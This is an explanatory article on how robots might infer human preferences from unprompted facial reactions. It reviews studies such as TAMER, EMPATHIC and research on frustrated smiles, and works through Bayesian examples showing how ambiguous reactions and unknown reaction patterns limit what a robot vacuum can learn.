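# Inferring human preferences from reactions when people have not been told how to react

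## What does it mean to learn from reactions nobody asked for?

When someone frowns at a robot vacuum cleaner, the frown may reveal something about how that person wants the floor cleaned. A robot with a camera could in principle detect the frown and change what it does. Research on this idea belongs to human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work and live together. It takes most of its mathematics from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that people scowl at vacuums and scold automatic doors unprompted, often without meaning to communicate with the machine.

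Suppose a robot vacuum has just turned away from a patch of crumbs, and someone frowns. If the frown is about the crumbs, the robot should go back. If it is about the noise, the robot should run more quietly, and if it is about the vacuum running at all during a phone call, the robot should stop. The frown might also be about an email, in which case the robot should carry on as before. The robot's software therefore has to determine whether the frown concerns the cleaning at all before it can learn anything about cleaning from it.

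### Preferences, rewards and feedback

A preference ranks one outcome above another. For example, someone might prefer two more minutes of vacuum noise to living with the crumbs. To make a machine act on a preference, researchers usually represent it as a reward function, a rule R that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with R(A) > R(B) whenever the person prefers A to B. If a clean patch counts for +5 and each minute of noise for −1, two extra minutes of vacuuming are worth it and six are not. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function in advance, but here the robot can't observe it and has to estimate it from what the person does.

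Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives on purpose to inform the robot, such as a button press, a rating or a correction. Implicit feedback is information that the robot extracts from behaviour the person did not mean as teaching. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, adds that the meaning of explicit feedback is apparent, whereas the robot has to infer the meaning of implicit feedback. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon points out that language does not fit neatly into either category, and that "good job" in a sarcastic tone is not praise.

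Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than facial reactions. The main reason to use reactions anyway is that people stop giving explicit feedback. Candon describes to AIhub a laboratory study in which people played a version of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot and could send it positive or negative feedback during the game. They sent little because they were busy playing. People keep reacting whether or not they are trying to teach, and Cui and colleagues argue that a robot could use these reactions "at no cost to the human". That is fair as a claim about effort, but pointing a camera at someone's face all day has other drawbacks, and the same paper lists breach of privacy among the risks.

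An unprompted reaction is nonverbal behaviour that someone shows in response to an agent (a robot or a program that acts) when nobody has told them to react or how to react. Unprompted reactions overlap with implicit feedback, but whether feedback is implicit depends on what the person intends rather than on what they have been told. Someone who glares at a robot vacuum in the hope that it will notice is giving explicit feedback, even though the reaction is unprompted. Experimenters control their instructions but cannot see intentions, so in practice they sort people by instructions and hope that intentions match, which is not a safe assumption. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), which tested whether a system could detect misunderstandings in human-robot conversation from users' faces, leaves open the question of when users intend to convey negative feedback to a robot.

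Learning a preference also differs from detecting emotions and detecting mistakes, two tasks that use the same cameras and often the same software. An emotion detector pointed at the sofa would output "angry". A mistake detector would output that something went wrong a few seconds ago. A preference learner would output a revised reward function that gives crumbs more weight relative to noise. None of these outputs determines the others, since a person can be angry at a vacuum that is doing its job well, and a robot that has correctly detected a mistake may still be unable to infer what the person would have liked instead. Candon observes that most work on reading nonverbal signals has tried to recognize particular emotional states or detect events.

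### What people know when they react

Reactions are easier to interpret when people have been told how to react. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe TAMER, a method they first published a year earlier, in which a person trains a program using only signals of approval and disapproval. The program predicts the signal Ĥ(s, a) that the trainer will give for action a in situation s. When a signal h arrives, the program adjusts its prediction to shrink the error h − Ĥ(s, a), then chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone told people training a Tetris player to press "p" for a good move and "n" for a bad one, to press repeatedly for emphasis, and to wait until a piece had landed before judging it. Those instructions settle nearly everything that was unclear about the frown: whom the signal is for, which event it is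 about, and whether it expresses approval or disapproval.

A first step towards learning from an unprompted frown is to ask people to teach with their faces. In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), one well-trained user taught a simulated gripper which grip to use on which object. The user was asked to show pleasure or displeasure through "simple, repeatable, and minutely distinguishable facial expressions" and to press a button whenever the agent misbehaved. The agent learned to cycle through the grips until the user's expression showed approval. In a test with a new object every round, it needed about 137 button presses over 15 rounds, against about 624 for an agent that could not see the face. Part of that gap is due to the choice of baseline, because the agent without the face knew objects only by their identity, which helps little when every object is new. The user's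 expressions were also deliberate signals, much like the Tetris trainers' key presses.

Other people are asked to press buttons while a camera films their faces. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a Super Mario game. The researchers kept the data of 498. They had told 254 of these that happy and sad faces would count as reward in addition to key presses, although only the key presses reached the agent. They had told the other 244 only about the keys, so the study recorded both prompted and unprompted reactions in the same setting. Even the 244 differed from the person on the sofa in one respect, because they were there to judge the agent and their expressions accompanied deliberate judgements of its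 moves.

Cui and colleagues had participants watch an agent at work without asking them to judge it. The participants had no buttons to press, and their pay depended on the agent's success. The researchers told them that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not how the recordings would be used. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first system to try to learn from people without explicitly telling them to teach or react.

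There seem to be no experiments on learning a preference from people, in public or at home, who have been told nothing at all. Their reactions are the most natural but also the hardest to collect ethically, which is probably a large part of the reason. Cui and colleagues obtained consent before collecting anything and debriefed their participants afterwards. They list recording people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent as a possible misuse of their method.

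The definition above excludes only the people who were told to use their faces. The museum visitors who knew only about keys, the paid observers and the person on the sofa all react unprompted. But they react under quite different conditions, so a result from an observer in a quiet room with nothing else to look at may not hold in a living room.

### Other things that go by the name of implicit feedback

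Research on "implicit feedback" also covers several other signals, and findings about one of them may not hold for faces.

A trainer's silence can be informative. Trainers who only punish say nothing about good moves, and those who only praise say nothing about bad ones, so a program that knows the trainer's habit can learn from silence. Taylor, Littman and colleagues built algorithms on this idea and found that interpreting silence accurately can speed up learning considerably. Knox and Stone's earlier TAMER makes no change when it receives no signal, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have quit, satisfied with the result. Both approaches assume a trainer, whereas a person sitting on the sofa with a blank face never agreed to grade anything.

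In research on search engines, "implicit feedback" usually means clicks. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of people using web search and compared their clicks with manual judgements of relevance. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", and hard to treat as absolute judgements. The same caution applies to faces, though a click is at least a choice among options the system displayed.

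Brain signals are also called implicit feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trains a robot on EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The person doesn't have to give feedback deliberately, but knows they are being measured because they have to wear the electrodes.

People also react through task actions, the things they do to get their own work done. Candon told AIhub that if a robot hands someone an object and the person puts it aside, that suggests it was the wrong object at that moment. At the time of the interview, she was testing the first version of her framework on making pizza with a robot, and it used only task actions, not facial expressions. An advantage of task actions is that people take them to get the result they want, which isn't why they frown. Someone who puts the cheese on top of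 the vegetables, for example, probably wants it there.

Implicit feedback, as defined earlier, includes clicks, task actions, and brain signals from someone who is not trying to teach. "Unprompted reaction" is a narrower term for what a person shows outwardly in response to the agent, mainly with the face, head and eyes.

### From a face to numbers

A camera captures a series of still images, 30 a second in the recordings of Cui and colleagues, and software has to reduce each image to a short list of numbers. These numbers often describe facial action units, which are coded movements of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as raising the lip corners or lowering the brows. Cui and colleagues used OpenFace 2.0, an existing toolkit that estimates how active each action unit is in every frame and how the head is tilted and turned (the head pose).

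To detect nods and shakes, which are changes in head pose, they subtracted a running average of the pose from each new pose reading and computed how fast the difference went back and forth. They also merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, so that a short smile would still show up in the merged record. The result goes into a reaction mapping, a learned model that estimates from recorded reactions how good or bad an event was for the person.

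Gaze, the direction in which the eyes point, can help show what a person is reacting to. Candon's online Space Invaders study used it together with facial reactions and head orientation. Some of what people show never reaches a model. Cui and colleagues mention micro-expressions, small movements that last less than half a second, which systems trained on acted or exaggerated faces can easily miss.

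There are other ways to encode a face. Veeriah and colleagues located 68 points on it, kept the 23 around the eyebrows and mouth, and let the agent learn which arrangements of those points came before a press of the button. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a ready-made classifier that sorts faces into eight categories, including happiness, anger and surprise. Their toy car, which was learning to navigate a maze, received +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one.

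An action unit records only that the brows went down, and the reaction mapping learns what that means. The rule in *DQN-TAMER* fixes the meaning in advance. Arakawa and colleagues report that their classifier got the sign of the feedback wrong around 15% of the time and that the car still learned well. But Cui and colleagues count this among the studies that asked people to teach with their faces, so the participants understood that a happy face meant "good". If an unprompted observer laughed at the car for driving into a wall, the classifier could identify the laugh correctly and the rule would still reward the car.

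### From buttons to observers

The idea of using faces is slightly older than TAMER. In 2007 Joost Broekens added a fixed reward for a person's emotional expressions to the reward a robot got from its task, and the robot learned faster; according to Li and colleagues, nine stickers on the face helped the software recognise the expressions. TAMER followed in 2008 with buttons only, and gave the field a standard way to treat human approval as something to predict. For the next decade most work on faces kept the person in the role of teacher, including the expressive user of *Face valuing* in 2016, the driver of the maze car in 2018 and half of the museum visitors in 2020. EMPATHIC dropped the teaching role later in 2020. By 2023 implicit human feedback had its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where Knox, a co-inventor of TAMER and co-author of EMPATHIC, presented the newer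 framework. Candon had started a doctorate hoping to learn from implicit feedback alone, but found that relying on it exclusively was, as she told AIhub, "just so hard", and by 2025 she was combining it with buttons.

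## Why can the same reaction mean opposite things?

One smile is enough to show why Candon found implicit feedback so hard to rely on. Suppose the robot vacuum gets stuck under the sofa and the person sitting there smiles. They may find the scene funny, or it may be the third time today and they have given up. They may be smiling at a message on their phone, or at a friend across the room who has noticed the vacuum too. They may also be someone who smiles at nearly everything. Before software can learn from a reaction like this, it needs at least rough answers to five questions:

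- Is the reaction positive or negative?
- Whom is it for?
- What is it about?
- How strong is it for this particular person?
- If there is no reaction, what does that mean?

A robot that gets the sign wrong learns the opposite of what the person wants.

### Is it positive or negative?

People often smile when things go wrong. For *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked 27 graduate students to try out a web form designed to annoy them. It displayed a large timer and an invented statistic that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. It rejected the students' entries, then made them solve nearly impossible CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots). At the end it asked them to explain to a camera why they had been slower than almost everyone else. Close to 90% of the students smiled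 while they were frustrated, and they reported significant frustration afterwards.

A separate group of 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience from memory and were encouraged to show their frustration. Close to 90% of them did not smile. The comparison isn't clean, because the groups were made up of different people, and one group was remembering a frustration while the other had just been through one. Still, the gap is very large, and software also performed differently on acted and natural reactions. Five standard classifiers sorted clips of faces and voices into frustration, delight and neutral. On average, they were right on 82% of the acted clips and 42% of the natural ones. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 38% on the natural clips.

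The way a smile changes over time may still show whether it expresses delight or frustration. The researchers took 34 clips of smiles from their recordings, 20 of students struggling with the form and 14 of students watching a video of a laughing baby. Ten people who watched the clips without sound recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. A classifier that tracked the intensity of each smile second by second identified 92% of the clips correctly, including every frustrated smile. The delighted smiles lasted about 14 seconds on average, compared with seven and a half for the frustrated ones, and built up gradually in some people.

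This is encouraging, but 34 clips are very few. Hoque and colleagues trained the classifier on all clips but one and tested it on the one left out, and they warn that this method can give optimistic results. The classifier may also have relied partly on clip length, because they padded the shorter clips with zeros. A smile at a long funny video could last longer simply because the video keeps going.

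People smile at faulty robots too. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, analysed 201 videos from five studies. The errors they found were either technical failures or violations of social norms, in which the robot departed from the script people expect an interaction to follow. Participants moved their heads a lot and made very few gestures. A later workshop report, *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots*, counts 578 error situations in these videos and adds that people often smiled during them.

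Some of these smiles may be sincere. The same workshop report describes an experiment in which people met either a robot with deliberate faults or one that worked flawlessly, and liked the faulty robot significantly better. A person may enjoy a robot's blunder and still want it to do the job properly. A robot that treated the smile as a reward would learn to repeat the blunder.

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, counted reactions to correct and incorrect behaviour separately. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. The researchers told them that the study was about how well people can teach a robot, and none of them guessed that it was about their reactions. The robot made one mistake on purpose and others happened by accident. After each attempt it asked whether it had danced correctly,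 and the person answered "affirmative" or "negative". Two coders counted what people did while they watched. These are some of the average counts per attempt:

| Reaction | Correct attempt | Attempt with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Glance away from the robot | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

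Head shakes best distinguish the robot's mistakes from its correct attempts. Frowns were more common during mistakes, but people also frowned during about one in five correct attempts. Smiles and nods were about twice as common during mistakes, although Hayes and colleagues associate both with correct dancing in their discussion.

With eleven people, this could be chance, so the researchers did not run significance tests. The counting rule may also have contributed. If someone said that an attempt was wrong, the coders counted everything that person had done during the attempt as a response to a mistake, even a nod at a correct move before the error. One participant did nod after each correct movement and stopped when the robot erred again.

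During one attempt, a participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes for a couple of seconds, looked away and frowned again, but then answered "affirmative". The frown may have had nothing to do with the dance. The participant may also have let a mistake pass to get on with the session, as some people did when the researchers first tried out the set-up. In that case, the spoken answer was wrong and the frown was the better guide to what the participant thought. This would be a problem for anyone training a reaction mapping on such data, because the spoken answer would normally be the ground-truth label, the value treated as correct.

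### Do faces show what people feel?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a smile or a frown expresses a feeling. The basic emotion view, which Paul Ekman developed from Darwin's ideas, holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression. For example, angry people lower their brows and tighten their eyelids and lips, and happy people raise their lip corners and cheeks (a Duchenne smile). According to *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images*, Ekman found that people from diverse cultures largely agreed on which emotion word fitted which face. People may also suppress or exaggerate an expression to suit their company, following what psychologists call display rules.

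On the behavioural ecology view, people use their faces to influence each other. A smile may be an offer of friendship and a scowl a warning, whatever the person feels. Cui and colleagues caution that the meaning of an expression may vary with the context and the person, citing a 2018 paper by Carlos Crivelli and Alan Fridlund, *Facial displays are tools for social influence*.

Researchers can test the basic emotion view by filming people during an emotional event and measuring the reliability and specificity of the predicted face. Reliability is how consistently the face appears when people feel the emotion. Specificity is how rarely it appears without that emotion. Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on both in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*.

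A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants to test how reliably people show the facial expression predicted for an emotion when they feel it. The intensity of the predicted expression correlated with the measured emotion at r = 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so one measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. For individual emotions, the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. In studies that counted how often the predicted expression occurred, it appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average.

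There is no comparable figure for specificity, because most studies do not report how often a face appears when the emotion is absent. This gap matters a lot for robots, which must infer what a person feels or wants from the face. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the predicted faces are neither reliable nor specific enough to justify inferring someone's emotional state. They add that facial movements still carry information, but that their meaning seems to depend much more on context than the basic emotion view assumes.

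People who pose an emotion make faces closer to the predicted ones than people who feel it, much as the company employees left out the smile when they acted frustrated. This may be partly because posed faces follow shared beliefs about what emotions look like. These beliefs vary between cultures. Māori in New Zealand and Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to express fear as a threat.

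Defenders of the basic emotion view can accept all this variation and still hold that each emotion has its own facial expression. They attribute the variation to other causes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, which sides with the critics, lists these causes as display rules, attempts to control one's emotions, cultural "accents", differences in facial muscles, random fluctuation and measurement error. All are plausible, and measurement error is certainly a problem for automatic systems. Barrett and colleagues report that in a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms for coding facial action units scored below 83% accuracy on images taken outside the laboratory. But with so many explanations available, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the view.

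The two sides agree more about the data than about the theory. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review that also covers work by Witkower and colleagues, finds general agreement that some facial expressions accompany some emotions more often than chance, but it describes the relationship as "weak and variable".

Much of the theoretical dispute makes little difference to a household robot, because even if Ekman is right, display rules and the other influences still prevent it from reading feelings directly from expressions. The dispute does affect which information the robot should look for next. On the basic emotion view, it mainly needs to correct for whatever distorts the expression, whereas on the behavioural ecology view, it first needs to work out who else is around and what the person might want from them.

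### Whom is it for?

Bowlers see their result with their backs to their friends and turn round a moment later, so watching them can help separate the effect of a feeling from the effect of an audience. In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) found that over 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled when looking at and talking to others, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare, the two ways of clearing all the pins. In a second study of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled while facing their friends. All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling*, a popular account, gives the figures after a strike or spare as 4% facing the pins and 42% after turning round. A bowler's pleasure is unlikely to increase that much in a few seconds, so the friends must account for most of the difference.

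Kraut and Johnston also observed hockey fans and pedestrians, whose feelings seem to have had some influence on whether they smiled. At a hockey game, where they observed 3,726 faces, fans smiled when they were socially involved, but also after events that favoured their team. Among the 663 pedestrians, those in conversation smiled far more often than the others, while good weather went with only a small increase in smiling. Kraut says in *Why Bowlers Smile* that others have replicated the research several times.

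Winning a judo match should make people happier than bowling a strike does, but in two field studies that Barrett and colleagues describe, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning fighters produced a Duchenne smile. All eight smiles in the first study came during a social interaction. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

The students with the broken web form were alone in the room, but their smiles may still have been social. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality and solitary smiling*, argues that people who are alone may still be interacting with someone in their minds. He found that people who watched a pleasant video while believing that a friend was watching it in another room smiled as much as people who watched it with friends. Hoque and colleagues suggest that their students may have been smiling at an imaginary companion, though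 they also consider that smiling helps people cope. The students were also explaining themselves to a camera when they smiled the smiles that the researchers counted, so they had an audience of sorts.

Fridlund's experiment is good evidence that an absent audience can affect smiling. But if any solitary smile can be explained by an imagined audience, the behavioural ecology view becomes as hard to refute as its rival.

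People also give a robot fewer nonverbal signals when no other human is there, according to research cited in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A household robot would therefore tend to get the fewest reactions from someone alone with it. It may see many more when friends are visiting, but some will be meant for the friends. If the owner grins at a guest while a robot vacuum circles a chair leg, the owner may be apologizing for the vacuum.

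Filming people in experiments may change how they react. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* acknowledges that its participants knew someone would watch their recordings, and that this may have affected their expressions. A robot that watches people through a camera may have the same effect on anyone who remembers it is there.

### What is it about?

People working alongside a robot react to their own performance as well as the robot's. Candon and colleagues raise this problem for their version of Space Invaders, in which a person and a program each control a spaceship. The player may grimace because the program got in the way or because they steered into a bullet.

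Teachers also have reason to frown at themselves. Four of the eleven people in the Hokey Pokey study partly blamed the robot's failures on their own demonstrations, for example because they skipped a move or didn't show it clearly. A frown during the robot's attempt could therefore be about the robot's dancing, the person's own teaching, or both. A robot that treated every such frown as a judgement of its last move would sometimes abandon a move it had copied correctly.

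The equipment can also provoke reactions. In a pilot for the web-form study, many participants felt awkward when they first looked into the camera, and they laughed with embarrassment or gave very short answers. Hoque and colleagues then added a second neutral question to the start of the session and used only the answers to the second as examples of a neutral expression. A household robot can't discard its first minute with a person as easily, but it could give less weight to the reactions it sees then.

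Even when a reaction is clearly about the robot, it may be unclear which action caused it. Cui and colleagues note that the delay between an event and a reaction varies, and that people sometimes react before an event because they see it coming. Hayes and colleagues could not reliably tell when a person had noticed a mistake, so they assigned reactions to the whole attempt with a limb rather than to single movements. This suited their study, but a robot learning to dance needs to know which movement was wrong.

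### How strong is it for this person?

People differ greatly in how much they show. Participants in the Hokey Pokey study showed an average of about 32 coded reactions. One showed 77.5 (presumably an average over the two coders), and the researchers found it fairly easy to predict whether that person would say "affirmative" or "negative". Three others showed around a dozen or fewer, and their answers were very difficult to predict. A rule that counted only large reactions as disapproval would rarely detect disapproval in these three, while a more sensitive rule would count every passing expression of the first person as disapproval.

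Averaging across people can hide a signal that is clear in individuals. When Hoque and colleagues plotted smile intensity for each student, a few students smiled at clearly different intensities when frustrated and when delighted. This difference disappeared when the researchers averaged them with the rest. Some students began their complaint about the form with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again, and one smiled in much the same way whether frustrated or delighted. Smile intensity would be a poor guide to that student's feelings, even for someone who knew the student well.

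The obvious remedy is to calibrate the robot to each person by observing their reactions to events whose value to them is already known. This should help with stable differences between people, such as a generally blank face, but it helps less when the same person reacts differently from one occasion to the next. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how the brain produces facial expressions, reports that expressions prompted by the same stimulus vary substantially within individuals as well as between them. In the Hokey Pokey study, some people seemed amused by the robot's first mistake and annoyed by later ones. A robot calibrated on their reactions to the first mistake would have learned that they smile at errors, which no longer held for the later mistakes.

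### What does no reaction mean?

In some of these studies, people most often showed no visible reaction, even when something important had happened. Most of the judo winners showed no Duchenne smile, and bowlers who had just thrown a strike mostly faced the pins without smiling. In the pooled laboratory studies, the predicted face was missing from nearly four out of five emotional episodes. Some of those people made a different face, but a system that looked only for the predicted one would have recorded nothing. A robot would be wrong to infer from an unsmiling face that the person doesn't care.

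Treating a lack of reaction as approval would be just as risky. The three quiet participants in the Hokey Pokey study mostly stood still with the same posture and expression, even during attempts they then told the robot were wrong. Other participants stopped watching. One looked away throughout a correct attempt, one was busy with an item from a pocket, and another with the instruction sheet. Hayes and colleagues suspect they were bored or frustrated. Either way, their lack of response gives the robot no information about the steps they did not see.

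Stillness can also be a reaction. According to *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots*, people sometimes stop moving when an error begins. Software that looks only for smiles, frowns and nods would detect no reaction from either someone frozen in surprise or someone reading the instruction sheet. Head direction and gaze could help to tell them apart if the robot's camera can clearly see the person's eyes.

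## What can a robot infer from an ambiguous reaction, and what can more data not settle?

A robot can use a smile as weak evidence even when the smile's meaning is uncertain. Its software can start with some probability that the person likes what the robot is doing and adjust it after each reaction. The resulting probability depends on what the software assumes about how this person reacts. More reactions will correct only some wrong assumptions.

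### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues define the problem of learning from implicit human feedback by adapting the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. Their version has eight parts, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩. For a robot vacuum, they would be:

- S, the set of states. A state includes where the vacuum and the crumbs are, and anything else that affects how the person reacts, such as a phone call.
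- A, the actions the vacuum can take.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- Rᴴ, the reward function of the human H, which the vacuum can't observe.
- Xᴴ, the set of possible observations of the person, such as short stretches of video of their face.
- Ξ (a capital xi), the observation function. It gives the probability of each observation, given what has happened so far and Rᴴ.
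- d₀, the probability of starting in each state.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The vacuum should maximise its expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward under Rᴴ. It receives only observations from Xᴴ, not the rewards themselves. These observations can arrive at any time and need not line up with its actions.

Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays the same over time, while reactions may change as the person's understanding of the task and the robot changes. Someone who stops frowning at the noise because they have come to expect it may dislike it as much as before.

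The students who smiled at a broken web form and the people who stood still while a robot danced wrongly differ in Ξ, whatever they wanted. If the vacuum's software had the right Ξ, it could work backwards from reactions to preferences with Bayes' rule:

P(R | x, h) = Ξ(x | h, R) · P(R) / P(x | h)

Here h is the history of states and actions, x is the reaction, and R is one candidate for the person's reward function. P(R) is the prior, the probability of that candidate before the reaction. The rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the reaction if that candidate were true, then divides by the overall probability of the reaction so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

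### Four smiles

Suppose the software considers only two possibilities: the person either likes the way the vacuum cleans under the sofa or doesn't. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It also assumes that the person smiles at this behaviour with probability 0.5 if they like it and 0.3 if they don't. (All these numbers are invented.) After one smile, the probability that they like it is

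0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.625.

If the person smiles on four separate occasions, and the smiles are independent once we know whether they like the behaviour, the probability that they like it becomes 0.5⁴ / (0.5⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.885. This result depends on the ratio of 0.5 to 0.3. If someone smiled with probability 0.9 whether or not they liked the behaviour, their smiles would give the robot no information. In Cui and colleagues' recordings, smiles did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events, so the real probabilities may be closer together than 0.5 and 0.3.

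If there is also a 0.4 chance that this person's pattern is reversed (they smile with probability 0.3 at what they like and 0.5 at what they dislike), the probability that they like the behaviour is only 0.525 after one smile and 0.577 after four. It never passes 0.6, however often they smile.

Suppose the vacuum cleans under the sofa a thousand times and the person smiles about five hundred times. That is enough data to be nearly certain that they smile at this behaviour half the time. But someone with the usual pattern who likes the behaviour would smile just as often as someone with the reversed pattern who dislikes it, so the data can't distinguish between them. The first had a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the second 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Their ratio stays at 3 to 2, which makes the probability of liking 0.6. It is above 0.5 only because the usual pattern is assumed to be more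 common.

A lasting reversal differs from noise because its errors all point the same way, so they don't cancel out over many smiles. Averaged over both patterns, the probability of a smile is 0.42 if the person likes the behaviour and 0.38 if they don't. Using these averages for every smile would give a probability of 0.73 that the person likes the behaviour after ten smiles, and 0.99 after fifty. Those figures would be correct if the person's pattern were drawn afresh for each smile, but not if it stays the same.

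Two robots can even draw opposite conclusions from the same smiles. If a second vacuum's software puts the chance of reversal at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the probability it assigns to liking falls towards 0.4, while the first one's rises towards 0.6. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes more general economic models in which agents who see the same endless sequence of signals, but are unsure how the signals relate to the truth, can still end up with different beliefs.

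### How calibration removes the limit

The robot can resolve the ambiguity by calibrating on events whose value is already known. Suppose it watches the person during ten events known to be good for them and ten known to be bad, and they smile at five of the good ones and three of the bad ones, as the usual pattern predicts on average. The probability of the usual pattern rises from 0.6 to 0.89, and so does the limit on how confident the robot can become from smiles at the vacuum. With fifty events of each kind and the same proportions, the limit passes 0.999.

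| Smiles at the vacuum | Pattern known to be usual | 0.4 chance of reversal | After 20 calibration events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.577 | 0.801 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.599 | 0.886 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.6 | 0.891 |

Calibration also helps if it turns out that a person smiles at what they dislike. The robot can then learn as much from their smiles as from anyone else's, by treating them as signs of disapproval.

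*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (2019) proves a related result for networks of agents that must estimate from earlier evidence how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. If the earlier evidence is limited, the agents' beliefs converge to a finite value, and several hypotheses may remain plausible. The agents reach certainty only if the earlier evidence is unlimited.

This still assumes that the calibration events have the value the robot assigns to them, and that the person reacts to the vacuum in the same way as to those events. The second assumption is less safe. Someone may smile at a gift and also laugh at a vacuum stuck under the sofa, and both reactions can be sincere. Reactions can also change over time, as in the Hokey Pokey study, so calibrating once may not be enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models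 of people's uncertainty and mistakes assume that the way people behave stays fixed over time.

### One smile is not thirty smiles

The figure of 0.885 assumes four separate smiles. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures a one-second smile in 30 frames. If the software treated each frame as an independent smile, it would multiply the odds by 5/3 thirty times. The odds that the person likes the behaviour would then be about 4.5 million to 1, instead of the 5 to 3 that one smile should give.

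The right calculation uses the probability of each frame given the frames before it. Once a smile has begun, the next frame will almost certainly show it too, whether or not the person likes the behaviour. Suppose a smile continues from one frame to the next with probability 0.98 if they like the behaviour and 0.97 if they don't. The 29 later frames then raise the probability that they like it from 0.625 to only 0.69. Some increase seems right, because the delighted smiles in the web-form study lasted longer than the frustrated ones.

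When Cui and colleagues moved from a simulated game to a robot sorting rubbish, they scored each aggregated frame for how positive it looked and took the mean over the whole movement. They reasoned that all the reactions during that movement came from a single hidden state, the person's understanding of what the robot was doing. Averaging prevents a long smile from counting as many smiles, but it also discards the order of the frames, so a smile that builds up slowly gets the same score as one that fades.

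Reactions on separate occasions can also be dependent. If a friend is visiting, the person may smile at the friend each of the four times the vacuum passes. Software that left the friend out of its states would count those smiles as four independent signs of approval.

### Does anyone choose to frown?

So far the probabilities of smiling have been given without justification. One way to derive them is to assume that people tend to do what serves their preferences. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person chooses better options exponentially more often than worse ones, and a parameter β describes how reliably they do so. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this model to interpret many kinds of human behaviour in the same way.

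Their method needs two ingredients. The first is a choice set C, the options the person had, whether or not anyone listed them. The second is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do, because the reward function applies only to the robot's behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c | R, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′))),

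where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose someone switches off a vacuum that was about to spend six minutes on a patch of crumbs. Switching it off grounds to the vacuum standing still, and leaving it alone, their only other option, grounds to six more minutes of cleaning. If a clean patch is worth +5 and each minute of noise −1, cleaning is worth −1 and standing still 0. With β = 1, this person would switch the vacuum off with probability 0.73. Someone who minded the noise half as much, at −0.5 a minute, would value the cleaning at +2 and switch it off with probability 0.12. If the robot considered the two equally likely beforehand, it should now put the probability that the person minds the noise more at 0.86. With β = 0.1, that probability would be only 0.54, so a robot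 that uses the wrong β will infer too much or too little from the reaction.

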